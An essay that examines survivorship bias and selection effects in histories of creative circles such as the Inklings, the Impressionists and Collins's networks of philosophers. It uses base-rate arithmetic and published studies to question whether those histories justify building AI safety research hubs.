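# Survivorship bias in histories of creative circles, and what those histories can say about AI safety hubs

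## The claim that great ideas come from close circles

The network theory of creativity is the view that the pattern of personal ties among thinkers, more than individual gifts, explains when and where major new ideas appear. Sociologists have developed it in detail for philosophers, painters and writers, and a looser version circulates among founders, funders and community organisers. James Mulholland, quoted in Interconnected's *Filtered for small groups* (2020), gives the looser version when he calls the small group "a repeated theme in the lives of the successful". Mulholland's examples include Benjamin Franklin's Junto club, the Inklings of J.R.R. Tolkien and C.S. Lewis, the Homebrew club of Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, and the Bloomsbury Group of Virginia Woolf and John Maynard Keynes.

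If the view is right, anyone who wants better ideas in some field should try to build groups like these. Whether it is right matters in AI safety, the research field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, because organisers there now run places meant to bring researchers together.

A circle is a small group whose members meet often, know one another's work and argue about it. Its density is the share of possible pairs of members who are in regular contact. Eight people make 28 possible pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), so if 21 of those pairs are in regular contact, the density is 0.75. A university department of 40 has 780 possible pairs. If every member is in regular contact with six colleagues, that makes only 120 pairs, a density of about 0.15. A large group therefore takes far more effort to make dense than a small one.

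### Randall Collins and the philosophers

The most ambitious version of the theory is *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), a 1,098-page book that took the American sociologist Randall Collins 25 years. Collins told Zócalo Public Square that he knew as a student that Kant, Fichte and Hegel belonged to one network, and later found that the famous Zen masters had belonged to similar networks. Gilbert (2016), who attacks the book in *Elias and the Sociology of Ideas*, still describes it as the dominant paradigm in the sociology of intellectual life.

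Collins starts small, with the face-to-face meeting. In a seminar that goes well, people in one room attend to the same thing and are aware of doing so together. A common mood builds up, and their talk and gestures fall into a rhythm. Collins calls such an encounter an interaction ritual. People leave it with a feeling that they belong to the group and with what he calls emotional energy, meaning confidence, drive and an appetite for more work. In *Interaction Ritual Chains*, his book on the mechanism, Collins holds that failed rituals, such as a seminar that goes badly, drain people of energy. Interaction rituals also have sacred objects, as religious rituals do. For philosophers the sacred object is truth, which they revere and fight over.

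To produce philosophy, a thinker needs both energy and what Collins calls cultural capital, a stock of existing ideas, arguments and open puzzles to work on. Each usually strengthens the other, but a thinker can have one without the other. According to a review of *The Sociology of Philosophies* in the *Canadian Journal of Sociology*, someone with plenty of energy and nothing to apply it to is likely to become frustrated and then lose that energy.

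According to Ralph Schroeder's review of *The Sociology of Philosophies*, Collins argues that face-to-face encounters have always been the mechanism of intellectual change and will remain so, and that neither print nor e-mail has changed this basic pattern. This claim matters to anyone deciding whether to rent a building for an AI safety hub.

Meetings link up over time into chains, in which the major philosophers of one generation are typically pupils of the major philosophers of the one before. Collins (2002), summarising his own theory in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, says that such pupils must take more than ideas from their teachers, since a pupil who only repeats the teacher earns no independent name. They pick up the teacher's ambition and a sense of what it is like to be at the centre of an argument, and then they break away. Contact with opponents also matters,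 because a thinker needs to know early where the next dispute is starting. Rudolf Carnap and Martin Heidegger emerged from the same network of teachers, though they came to represent opposite ideas of what philosophy is.

In Collins's account, thinkers also compete for attention, and an intellectual field is an attention space with room for only a few positions at a time. Under his "law of small numbers", a creative field has at least two rival positions, more often three or more, and rarely as many as six. There are at least two because an argument needs an opponent, and a dispute between two camps tends to produce a third that mediates or rejects both. Anthony Quinton's 1999 review in The New York Review of Books gives a practical reason for the upper limit. A philosopher has to know rival positions well enough to defend against them, and two or three are about as many as a person busy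 with their own ideas can manage.

The law explains failures as well as successes. Arthur Schopenhauer had studied under Fichte and had good sponsors in Goethe's circle at Weimar and Jena. He lectured at Berlin in 1820, just as Hegel was becoming the culminating figure of German Idealism, and failed badly to win attention. On Collins's account, the Idealists had filled every slot, and Schopenhauer's philosophy looked like one more variant of Fichte's. A reaction against Hegel in the 1850s and 1860s opened new slots, and Schopenhauer lived long enough to fill one. For Collins, then, good connections allow a person to compete for attention, but most who compete still fail.

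Collins argues that money and politics affect ideas indirectly. They strengthen or destroy the institutions that give thinkers a living, such as monasteries, courts, universities and publishing markets, and the thinkers then regroup to fit the support available. Schools that are losing support merge, while a school with growing support splits into rival camps, as the German Idealists did when the modern research university was taking shape. Collins also finds that the most innovative periods were those in which several rival networks met in one or a few centres. His model case is Athens in the time of Socrates, where networks from Ionia and the Greek colonies of Italy converged.

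The evidence for this is a set of 56 diagrams that link philosophers to their teachers, pupils, allies and opponents in ancient Greece, the Islamic world, medieval Christendom, the modern West, India, China and Japan. Based on how many pages the philosophers receive in histories of philosophy, Collins classifies 136 as major, 366 as secondary and 2,152 as minor, for a total of 2,654. The *Canadian Journal of Sociology* review compares this total with a world population of about 23 billion between 600 BCE and 1900, which works out to roughly one person in nine million.

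The major figures have the most links in the diagrams. Circles also recur, and only about 15 of them dominated European philosophy between 1600 and 1965. A typical circle had an organiser, who found the resources, and an intellectual leader, who came to stand for its doctrine. Marin Mersenne was the organiser for Descartes, and Fichte for Kant. The theory implies that few great philosophers worked in isolation. Collins argues that some apparent loners, such as the logician Gottlob Frege, were less isolated than they look. Quinton offers Giambattista Vico in Naples and Bernard Bolzano in Prague as counterexamples. Neither had local equals to argue with, and Quinton thinks both were major philosophers, though Collins ranks them as secondary.

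Collins argues that great thinkers tend to have many connections and that their position in the network helps make them great. Intellectual heroes, he writes, "are made, not born". In his account, some promising young people start from favourable positions in the network and gain energy, while others fade or never get near the centre of activity.

### Michael Farrell's collaborative circles

While Collins works at the scale of civilisations, the sociologist Michael Farrell studies small groups of friends. His *Collaborative Circles* (2001) covers six: the French Impressionists; Sigmund Freud and his early confidants; the Inklings; the Fugitive Poets of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee; the writers around Joseph Conrad and Ford Madox Ford at Rye in England; and the Ultras, early American campaigners for women's rights who included Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony. The podcast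 Oddly Influenced, in *Collaborative Circles, part 1*, reads out a definition of such a circle that begins with "a primary group consisting of peers who share similar occupational goals". Through long discussion, these peers come to share a vision of what good work is, which each then expresses in their own way.

Farrell differs from Collins in his focus on peers. As Frances Phillips explains in a review of *Collaborative Circles*, Farrell's groups grow out of a common grievance against teachers and other authorities, not out of the tie between teacher and pupil. Farrell finds seven stages in the life of a circle, and the Impressionists show most of them clearly.

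The first stage is formation. In the early 1860s Frédéric Bazille, Auguste Renoir, Alfred Sisley and Claude Monet met as students in Charles Gleyre's Paris studio, where Bazille was the "gatekeeper" who picked out compatible people. The second stage is rebellion against authority. Gleyre criticised the students' pictures, which made him a convenient target. The third is a quest for a new vision, which the painters pursued in loud arguments at a café on Thursday nights. The fourth is creative work, often in pairs. In the summer of 1869 Monet and Renoir painted side by side at a resort west of Paris and worked out the short strokes and unmixed colours that became characteristic of the style. The fifth is collective action, when the group takes on a large common project, in this case its own exhibitions. Conflict and the strain of that project lead to the sixth stage, separation. The seventh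 and last is a nostalgic reunion, when old members reconnect and support one another, though never as intensely as before. A circle is often active for ten or twenty years.

Farrell gives most weight to pairs of members. In the closest pairs, the two share ideas so freely that they lose track of who thought of what. In other pairs, one partner mainly listens, as Wilhelm Fliess did for Freud.

His account of the Inklings shows how a listener can help a writer. Tolkien had worked on his private mythology since he was eighteen and had shown it to one person, an old mentor, who in 1925 advised him to drop it. In December 1929 he lent part of it to Lewis. Lewis wrote back with delight, then sent detailed criticisms in the form of mock footnotes by invented scholars, and Tolkien rewrote most of the lines Lewis had picked out. In the excerpt from Farrell's first chapter that accompanies Phillips's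 review, Tolkien says many years later that he owed Lewis "sheer encouragement", and that only Lewis had given him the idea that "my stuff could be more than a private hobby". A member of a circle could hardly say more directly that his work depended on a friend.

### Scenius

The musician Brian Eno gave the idea its popular name, "scenius," which *A Year with Swollen Appendices* (Eno, 1996) defines as the intelligence and intuition of a whole cultural scene, the communal form of genius. He was fed up with art histories that present a series of gifted individuals who appear from nowhere. His examples are Russia between 1905 and 1915, Dada in France, American experimental music around 1960, the psychedelic scene of the sixties, and punk. Eno accepts that these scenes had remarkable people in them, but he wants to know how the scenes nurtured them.

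Eno used "scenius" to mean something larger than a small circle, though the two terms are often used interchangeably. He writes of "very large numbers of people and circumstances", and of small contributions that people made in isolation. A scene that large would have a low density overall, even if the cliques within it were dense.

In The Technium's *Scenius, or Communal Genius*, the writer Kevin Kelly lists the Inklings and the Bloomsbury Group alongside Bell Labs and Silicon Valley. He names four conditions that nurture a scenius: mutual appreciation, rapid exchange of tools and techniques, success that the whole scene can claim, and neighbours who tolerate novelty. He doubts that a scenius can be made to order. He says that companies, universities and cities keep trying but very few have come close, and that the best an outsider can do is avoid killing one that has already started.

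### From history to policy

Others are more hopeful. Fractal began in 2021 as a New York apartment where friends held weekly dinners with five-minute talks. It grew into what Fractal NYC's *Fractal Collective* calls a neighbourhood campus, with classes in living rooms and a co-working space. In spring 2025 it launched a programme to teach other groups to do the same. One of the organisers, a former Director of Growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, advertised the programme to effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI safety.

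The advertisement *Build a walkable campus with fellow EAs* bases its plan on historical examples of tight networks that produced lasting innovations and institutions: the Founding Fathers, Bell Labs, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Renaissance Florence. The organisers write that such scenes, or sceniuses, usually thrive when members live near one another and are keen to work together, and they "suspect" that other groups can recreate these two conditions. The programme is meant to reproduce both conditions, and it will have succeeded if groups working on high-impact projects create sceniuses all over the world.

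The organisers hedge the claim with the word "suspect", and they give a second reason for joining that doesn't depend on history: living near friends is pleasant and guards against burnout. Still, the historical argument persuaded people. One reader replied that history had demonstrated the idea, and added the Inklings, the Bloomsbury Group and the Fabian Society to the list. A group in Switzerland was already taking part, and Fractal Toronto signed up for the June and July course.

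Fractal is a general scheme for neighbourhoods. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is the hub, a place such as a shared office, campus or city where organisers bring researchers together. Constellation, in Berkeley, California, runs weekly seminars and workshops under the heading "Getting the right people in the same room." The newsletter AI Safety Events & Training (2026) carried a call for a three-month residency, inspired by Constellation's own, at a new hub in Beijing. The history of creative circles is a large part of what makes hubs sound promising, though the case for and against them does not rest on history alone.

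Survivorship bias affects how much histories of creative circles support the claim that great ideas come from close circles. It is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a filter, such as lasting fame, without seeing the cases that failed. Someone who judges the builders of 1800 by the houses still standing makes this mistake, because the bad houses fell down long ago.

Four objections need an answer before anyone treats the famous circles as evidence for building new ones:

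- Writers chose the circles after they had become famous.
- They left out circles that were just as dense and produced little.
- They gave the network credit for talent that the members had brought with them.
- They never separated cause from correlation, so a circle may have grown dense because its members were already doing exciting work, or money arriving in a city may have produced both the friendships and the ideas.

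## What a list of famous circles can and cannot show

People who cite the Inklings or Renaissance Florence as a reason to build new circles may be making any of three claims. The first is that density is necessary for a breakthrough. The second is that dense groups do better work on average than loose ones. The third is that density widens the spread of results, producing more triumphs and more disasters, whatever it does to the average.

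Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Every novelist can read, so reading is necessary for writing novels, but a person who learns to read is very unlikely to write one. Which claim is true also affects what a field should do. If density is necessary, a field without a dense group needs one, though a tenth might add nothing. If density raises the average, most groups would gain from more of it. If density only widens the spread of outcomes, whether it is worth having depends on how bad the failures are.

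Collins comes close to the necessity claim when he argues that few great philosophers worked in isolation. But the Fractal organisers are recruiting groups that have not produced anything yet, so their case depends on a different claim, that density improves the chances of a group picked in advance. Simple arithmetic shows why a list of famous circles cannot establish this.

### The missing base rate

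P(success) is the share of all groups that produce a breakthrough. P(dense), the base rate of density, is the share of all comparable groups, successful or not, that were dense. A vertical bar means "among", so P(success | dense) is the share of dense groups that succeed, and P(dense | success) is the share of successful groups that were dense. The last two are easy to confuse, and doing so causes most of the mistakes in interpreting a list of famous circles.

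There are two ways to work out what share of all groups are both dense and successful. One can start with the dense groups and take the fraction that succeed, or start with the successful groups and take the fraction that are dense. Both routes lead to the same number:

P(success | dense) × P(dense) = P(dense | success) × P(success)

Dividing both sides by P(dense) × P(success) gives:

P(success | dense) / P(success) = P(dense | success) / P(dense)

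The left side is how many times more likely a dense group is to succeed than a group picked at random, which is what an organiser wants to know. A historian can estimate the top term on the right side from a list of successes, but the bottom term is the base rate, which such a list doesn't contain.

Suppose there were 1,000 groups in some field, 10 of them made breakthroughs, and 8 of those 10 were dense. That sounds like good evidence for density. Whether it is depends on how many of the 1,000 were dense:

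| Dense groups among the 1,000 | Success rate of dense groups | Success rate of the rest | Dense groups compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 of 200 = 4% | 2 of 800 = 0.25% | 16 times as high |
| 500 | 8 of 500 = 1.6% | 2 of 500 = 0.4% | 4 times as high |
| 800 | 8 of 800 = 1% | 2 of 200 = 1% | the same |
| 950 | 8 of 950 = 0.84% | 2 of 50 = 4% | about a fifth as high |

The same ten success stories appear in every row, so a historian could study all ten groups in detail and still not know whether density multiplied their chances of success by sixteen or cut them by four-fifths.

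The extreme case is a trait that everybody has. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, as Marina Krakovsky (2004) reports in an article for Stanford's business school. Nobody thinks brushing explains their success, because everyone knows that unsuccessful executives do it too. But hardly anyone knows how dense the unsuccessful groups were.

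Many of them may have been dense, since any eight people who sit round one table every week have a density of 1. The answer can depend on which groups the Inklings are compared with. If the right comparison is other small clubs of writers, nearly all of those clubs may have been dense, and the bottom row of the table is the relevant one. If it is every set of eight writers who lived in the same city, very few were dense and the top row is closer. The investor Aileen Lee had the same difficulty choosing a comparison group in a 2013 article on "unicorns", start-ups valued at more than a billion dollars, and wrote that "figuring out the denominator to unicorn probability is hard".

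Ignoring the base rate can also make a strong predictor, such as early success in sport, look useless. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reports that 72% of athletes who compete internationally as adults had not done so as juniors. But fewer than 1% of young athletes reach an international junior championship, so the right side of the identity is 28% divided by at most 1%, or roughly 28 or more. Güllich and colleagues put the odds ratio at 49, based on seven samples covering 1.8 million athletes. Competing internationally as a junior is therefore a very strong predictor of doing so as an adult, even though most adult internationals had not done it. Likewise, a trait that most famous groups shared may predict nothing if it was just as common among other groups.

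Many lists of circles are also flawed because their compilers went looking for circles. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) call this selection on the independent variable, which means choosing successes because they have the feature the writer wants to discuss. In their invented example, 4 of the 5 successes in a writer's sample have some feature, but only 6 of all 17 successes have it, and across the whole population it is more common among failures than among successes.

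Mulholland's examples of successful small groups are open to this objection. He could have found groups like the Junto and the Homebrew Computer Club even if most breakthroughs had come from people working alone. Farrell's six groups are all circles because circles were his subject. Lists like these do not give even the numerator of the fraction. Collins's evidence is stronger here because he ranked philosophers without regard to their connections, which gave isolated thinkers a chance to appear.

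Business writers have made both mistakes on a large scale. For *Good to Great*, which sold more than three million copies, Jim Collins picked 11 companies out of 1,435 because their shares had beaten the market over 40 years, and then looked for what they had in common. *How the Survivor Bias Distorts Reality*, Michael Shermer's article in Scientific American, reports the economist Gary Smith's finding that six of the 11 did worse than the market from 2001 to 2012. An earlier bestseller, *In Search of Excellence*, had praised 43 companies, and of the 35 with publicly traded shares, 20 went on to do worse than average. Choosing companies at random would have worked about as well. Smith recommends starting from a list of companies at the beginning of the period, choosing the promising ones by stated criteria, and only then looking at how they did.

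The same mistake can lead to bad policy. Beerbrarian's *the subtle joys of selecting on* (2013) quotes the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who describes analysts who studied a handful of fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil. These countries had all kept tight control over workers during their years of fastest growth, so the analysts credited labour repression with some of the growth. Beerbrarian points out that a government that believed this might start suppressing its unions.

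Correcting the error takes only a sample of the failed groups. Lifchits and colleagues mention a method that statisticians use for rare events, in which they keep all the successes, draw a random sample of the failures and adjust for the difference in sampling. In the example of 1,000 groups, about 19% of the failures were dense if 200 groups were dense overall, compared with 80% if 800 were. A random sample of 100 failures would be more than enough to distinguish these cases, but it is hard to find failed groups to sample from.

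### How worse groups can produce more breakthroughs

Even if someone found the base rate, and dense groups turned out to succeed more often than loose ones, it would not follow that density improves the work of a typical group.

*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) shows that a risky practice can look beneficial among surviving organisations even if it has no relation to performance in the full population. For example, cautious and risky firms might both score 0 on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively, so the risky firms' scores are more spread out. Removing every firm that scores below 0 would eliminate half of each kind. The cautious survivors would then average 0.8 and the risky survivors 1.6, so risk-taking would seem to double performance even though it made no difference to the average across all firms.

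Denrell told Krakovsky that the idea came to him in a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker described these entrepreneurs as unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". A person who gives up early, or who cannot persuade anyone to invest, loses very little.

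Close circles plausibly sustain bad projects as well as good ones, because neither the emotional energy that Collins describes nor the encouragement that Lewis gave Tolkien depends on the ideas being good. Friends who encourage one another may spend ten years on a great project or a hopeless one, where a more isolated person would have dropped either.

The effect can be strong enough to hide a real disadvantage. In a hypothetical example, each group gets a score for the quality of its work, and the scores for each type of group are normally distributed. Loose groups have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dense groups have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, so they are worse on average but more variable. A group becomes famous if it scores above 4.

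For a loose group, 4 is four standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about 0.003%. For a dense group, 4 is five points above the mean, which is only two and a half standard deviations, and the chance is about 0.62%. Dense groups therefore become famous about 200 times as often. Lower bars give very different ratios:

| A group must score above | Loose groups that pass | Dense groups that pass | Dense rate ÷ loose rate |
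|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 3 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.62% | 196 |

Suppose a field has 500 dense groups and 500 loose ones. About three of the dense groups will become famous, and there is less than a 2% chance that any of the loose ones will. A historian who knows that half of all the groups were dense could correctly conclude that dense groups produce more breakthroughs, but would be wrong to conclude that density makes groups better. To discover that mistake, the historian would have to assess the work of the ordinary, forgotten groups, which takes far more than counting them.

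The table also shows that looking only at the very greatest circles does not help, because the higher the bar, the more a group's place on the list depends on spread. *A normative theory of luck* draws a similar lesson from a 1991 model by the organisational theorist James March, in which the winners of an intense competition are likely to be those who took excessive risks. Selection can mislead even when risk-taking plays no part. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens model agents whose results mix skill and luck. If luck persists from one period to the next and occasionally comes in very large amounts, the average skill of the survivors first rises as selection continues and then falls.

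### When spread is worth having

A funder might accept all this and still want dense groups. The bad poetry written in forgotten circles did little harm, and a few people in such groups wrote books like *The Lord of the Rings*. A funder who cares only about the best results should prefer the groups that produce them, even if their average is lower.

That reasoning is sound if the best results are worth enough to make up for the extra failures. Dense groups in the example score below −4 about 6.7% of the time, which is roughly 2,100 times as often as loose groups do and eleven times as often as dense groups score above 4. If a very bad result wastes only the rent, dense groups are clearly better. If a score below −4 does active harm, a breakthrough, meaning a score above 4, has to do about eleven times as much good as that harm for dense groups to be better, ignoring the scores in between.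 If every point of score is worth the same, only the average matters, and loose groups are better.

Poetry easily meets the condition, but AI safety may not, because a close group that convinces itself that an unsound safety method works might also convince a company to rely on it.

The number of groups also matters if a funder can keep the best result and discard the others. With one group, the expected score is 0 if the group is loose and −1 if it is dense. With four, the expected score of the best group is about the same for both kinds, at 1.03 for loose groups and 1.06 for dense ones. With ten, it is 1.54 for loose groups and 2.08 for dense ones. So this version of the argument favours funding many small groups over funding a single building. It also requires someone to identify the best result, which can take decades in research.

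The numbers above are invented, though, so they don't show that dense groups are more variable. Density could plausibly have the opposite effect. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulates scientific communities whose members prefer to adopt theories that appear successful. The more strongly members copied success in this way, the narrower the spread became, with the best theories getting worse (a correlation of −0.57) and the worst getting better (0.36), while average performance barely changed (−0.05).

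The simulation varied how much people copied success, not density, but people in close contact can copy one another more easily. A circle might widen the spread if its members spur each other on, and narrow it if they converge on whatever the most admired member is doing. Farrell's Impressionists seem to have done some of each, since they developed a shared style and then held exhibitions that the art establishment might have laughed at. We can't tell from the famous cases which effect is more common, because circles that converged on something mediocre did not become famous.

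### What success stories do to readers

This would not matter much if readers discounted lists of successes on their own. Lifchits and colleagues tested in an experiment whether they do.

In one experiment, 1,650 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each bet on one of two unnamed company founders, a college graduate or a college dropout. They received 50 cents for taking part and another dollar if the founder they chose had started a unicorn.

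Before betting, some participants saw five unicorns, each with the name of a founder who had graduated, while others saw the same companies with the names of founders who had dropped out. A control group saw no examples. The researchers could use the same companies for both groups because each had a graduate and a dropout among its founders. Spotify, for instance, was founded by Martin Lorentzon, who graduated, and Daniel Ek, who did not.

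The researchers told those who saw examples that plenty of unicorns had founders of the opposite kind, and asked questions to check that they understood how one-sided the examples were. They also explained that the two founders in the bet would come from a representative database that left out the companies on the screen. They excluded anyone who failed these checks from the analysis, which left 1,317 people.

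Of the participants who had seen five graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen five dropouts and 47% of the control group. Seeing one list rather than the other changed the share who bet on the graduate by 55 percentage points, even though the participants knew the lists were one-sided.

Lifchits and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice between two options can exaggerate a small change of mind, because someone close to indifferent may switch after only a slight shift in opinion. But 85% of the participants who saw graduates and 78% of those who saw dropouts said they were at least "fairly confident". Many also explained their choice with a cause that nobody had suggested, for example that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative. People who saw no examples offered explanations even more often, so the examples did not create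 the habit of explaining, but they did influence which side the explanations favoured. Of the explanations from people who had seen graduates, 85% favoured graduates, compared with 38% from people who had seen dropouts.

Lifchits and colleagues use the identity above to show that the participants should have ignored the five examples. Because someone had picked those founders for being graduates, the participants could learn from them only that some successful founders are graduates, not how common graduates are among them.

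A funder deciding how to spend a year's budget will presumably think harder than someone paid 50 cents for a task. But real histories of circles run to hundreds of pages, with vivid characters and a theory of why the circle worked, and their readers seldom have to answer questions about selection. The reader who told the Fractal organisers that history had demonstrated their idea offered three more successes and no failures.

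Readers can't rely on general knowledge to correct a one-sided list, because that knowledge is one-sided too. *The Failure Gap* (2026) compared real failure rates with their coverage in 2.4 million news articles, on social media and in online reviews, and found that failure was under-reported in every domain. In one case, people who read glowing Amazon reviews of the painkiller Advil lowered their estimate of how often it fails from 30% to 7%, although the actual rate was 52%.

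### Comparing the great with the merely good

A historian who cannot find the failed circles might instead compare the greatest circles with the ones just below them. Collins does something similar when he observes that major philosophers have more links than secondary ones. Researchers who study expertise have relied on such comparisons for years, and a recent preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, examines how they go wrong.

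Güllich and colleagues reviewed evidence on 34,839 top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and leading chess players, and found that the very best had often been worse in their youth than those who ended up just below them. The world's top three chess players of the past decade peaked 48 Elo points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been rated 62 points lower at age 14. That comparison covers only 24 players, though the researchers report the same pattern in athletics and science. They conclude that the route to the very top differs from the route to being merely excellent.

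*Studying the Best Can Mislead* shows that selection alone can produce such reversals. *Jumping to Conclusions* illustrates this with volleyball. Height and jumping ability are uncorrelated in the general population, but competitive volleyball players need one or the other, so the short players who make the team are good jumpers. Among players, height and jumping ability therefore appear to trade off. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

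Suppose a creative group can become known either by being dense or by having a rich patron. If half of 1,000 groups are dense, half have patrons, and the two traits are unrelated, there are 250 groups of each combination. The 250 with neither trait disappear from history. Half of the 500 surviving dense groups have patrons, while all 250 surviving loose groups do. A historian of the survivors would report that close friendship reduces a group's need for money, or perhaps that patrons dislike cliques. Both conclusions would be unfounded, because the pattern comes entirely from the missing 250 groups.

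The geneticist Michel Nivard has made this objection to Güllich and colleagues. In a passage quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), he argues that early and adult performance rise together in the whole population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. In their review, Güllich and colleagues had already argued that neither a restricted range of scores nor the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme on a second measurement would account for a negative relationship. That may be so, but Berkson's paradox is a different effect and does produce negative relationships. The top performers may still have developed differently, but the elite data alone cannot show that they did.

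The preprint supports its case with simulations and with records that follow chess players and athletes over time. The size of the distortion depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researcher defines the elite. The preprint also finds that selection can make real relationships look smaller and make a weak benefit indistinguishable from a weak harm. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes a dispute involving this kind of selection, in which some researchers found no strong link between cognitive ability and skill among experts and concluded that ability plays no part in becoming an expert.

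This is as much a problem for sceptics of the network theory as for its supporters. Even if the denser famous circles did no better than the others, density might still have helped all of them become famous.

### What histories of successes are good for

The histories are still useful, partly because they can test whether density is necessary for breakthroughs. A single clear breakthrough by an isolated thinker would show that it isn't, and a historian can find one without studying failures. If Quinton is right about Vico and Bolzano, a close local circle is not strictly necessary for major philosophy, though it may still help. Collins has to answer such cases carefully, because if he plays down the importance of every isolated thinker or finds each one a network, no case could refute his theory.

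Confirming that breakthroughs require dense groups is much harder than refuting it. If 95% of all groups were dense, ten breakthroughs in a row would come from dense groups about 60% of the time even if density made no difference. If a historian picked ten breakthroughs at random and all ten came from dense groups, up to a quarter of all breakthroughs could still come from elsewhere without making that result very surprising.

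Successes are also a good source of hypotheses. Farrell noticed that much of the creative work in his circles happened in pairs, which would have been hard to guess from the density of the whole group. An organiser could test that on new groups. Commoncog's *Stop Worrying About Survivorship Bias With This One Weird Trick*, an essay for people in business, defends reading success stories on roughly these grounds. It draws on the psychologist Rand Spiro's finding that expert doctors diagnose unusual patients by comparing them with pieces of many earlier cases. A doctor who reads a case study of a heart attack learns another form a heart attack can take, and need not worry whether the case is typical. The essay argues that business readers should treat company histories the same way, and take from each only that "this is something that can happen".

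The essay's evidence that this works is partly that Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger read a great deal of business history. But this evidence also comes from successes, and failed investors may have read just as much. The advice is still reasonable, though, as Commoncog openly accepts, someone who reads history this way can no longer cite it with confidence to justify a decision. By that standard, the Inklings show that a weekly meeting of friends can help produce great books, but an organiser who wants to claim that such meetings usually help needs other evidence.

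Finally, a history can trace how something happened in a single case in more detail than any statistical study. For example, Tolkien revised his mythology after Lewis criticised it, and the order of events and the changes on the page leave very little doubt that Lewis affected that text. It is less certain whether Tolkien would have finished his books without him. To estimate how often a friend like Lewis determines whether a writer finishes, a researcher would also need to count the writers who had such a friend and finished nothing, and those who finished without one.

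## How fame decides which circles and friendships are recorded

Collins's evidence is stronger than a list of famous circles, but it is mainly the finding that the greater philosophers have more links to other philosophers. That supports the network theory only if judgments of greatness and records of links did not influence each other.

Suppose a school wants to know whether pupils who sit at the front get better marks. At the end of the year, the head asks a teacher to write down from memory who sat where. The teacher remembers where the best pupils sat but has forgotten many of the others. The teacher may also place a good pupil at the front because good pupils usually sit there. Front seats and good marks will then seem to go together even if sitting at the front made no difference. The school could avoid this problem by using a seating plan from September, made before the marks were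 known.

Random mistakes do less harm. A teacher who mixes up the seats without regard to the marks will only make a real link between seats and marks look weaker than it is. The mistakes to look for in a history of thinkers are those that credit well-connected people with extra fame, or famous people with extra connections.

### Counting pages

Lundberg (2014), in *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis*, calls Collins's ranking of philosophers by page counts crude, but reports that Collins defends it as a sign of how far a philosopher's ideas have reached later generations. For Greek thought between 600 BC and AD 600, Collins adds a top category of "dominant" philosophers. He then counts each philosopher's upstream contacts, meaning predecessors and contemporaries, and downstream contacts, meaning disciples:

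| Greek philosophers | Dominant | Major | Secondary | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of philosophers | 8 | 20 | 68 | 237 |
| Average upstream contacts | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Average downstream contacts | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Collins also finds that the top philosophers tended to know one another, but the evidence for this second pattern is much weaker. Of the 28 dominant and major philosophers, 18 (64%) had contact with someone else in that group, compared with 33 of the 68 secondary philosophers (49%). With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in six.

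In The New York Review of Books, Quinton defends the ranking because Collins used detailed, scholarly works such as the Cambridge histories and most of the results look reasonable. But he finds some of them odd. Herbert Spencer ranks as a major philosopher, though experts never took him seriously, and Collins has to promote obscure Greeks such as Arcesilaus and Anaximander, of whom only one sentence survives, to fit his claim that each generation has two stars.

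Spencer's high rank may be a harmless error. The errors about Anaximander and Arcesilaus are more worrying, because both men appear in the chains of eminent teachers and pupils that Collins lists in his introduction. Anaximander comes between Thales and Anaximenes, and Arcesilaus between Theophrastus and Chrysippus. Two cases prove little, but errors like these would make connections look more important than they were.

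Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, admires Collins's book but objects that its main database consists of professional histories of philosophy from the twentieth century, when scholars disagreed intensely about the boundary between philosophy and other subjects. Karl Popper, Friedrich Hayek, Thomas Kuhn and Noam Chomsky all resisted the trend towards a specialised profession, and academic philosophers accused each of them of falling short as a philosopher. Fuller thinks Collins accepts this professional view of the past too readily. He suggests that writers on ethics, law, politics and art may rank low in Collins's list because they were "typically more than just philosophers".

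Fuller complains mainly about which subjects the histories favour, but his complaint affects the network theory too. Professional philosophers train one another, so their historians may well give most space to the line of teachers and pupils that leads to the present profession. Someone who argued mainly with lawyers or painters would get fewer pages and also appear to have fewer contacts, because the lawyers and painters would not be on the list.

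### When pupils make the teacher famous

Better histories would not remove the problem entirely. Later philosophers decide who was great, and Collins then maps the connections among the people they chose. He measures creativity by how many generations a thinker's ideas last, and pupils help pass those ideas on. Having many pupils can therefore raise a philosopher's score for both greatness and connections.

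In the Greek table, the dominant philosophers have ten times as many downstream contacts as the minor ones. This shows little about where ideas come from, since disciples who arrive after their teacher has had an idea cannot have helped produce it. The upstream row is better evidence, with a ratio still above five to one. But that row includes contemporaries, some of whom may have sought out a philosopher who was already well known. As Lundberg points out, the theory holds only if early contacts lead to later achievements, so contacts made after a thinker was already known cannot confirm it.

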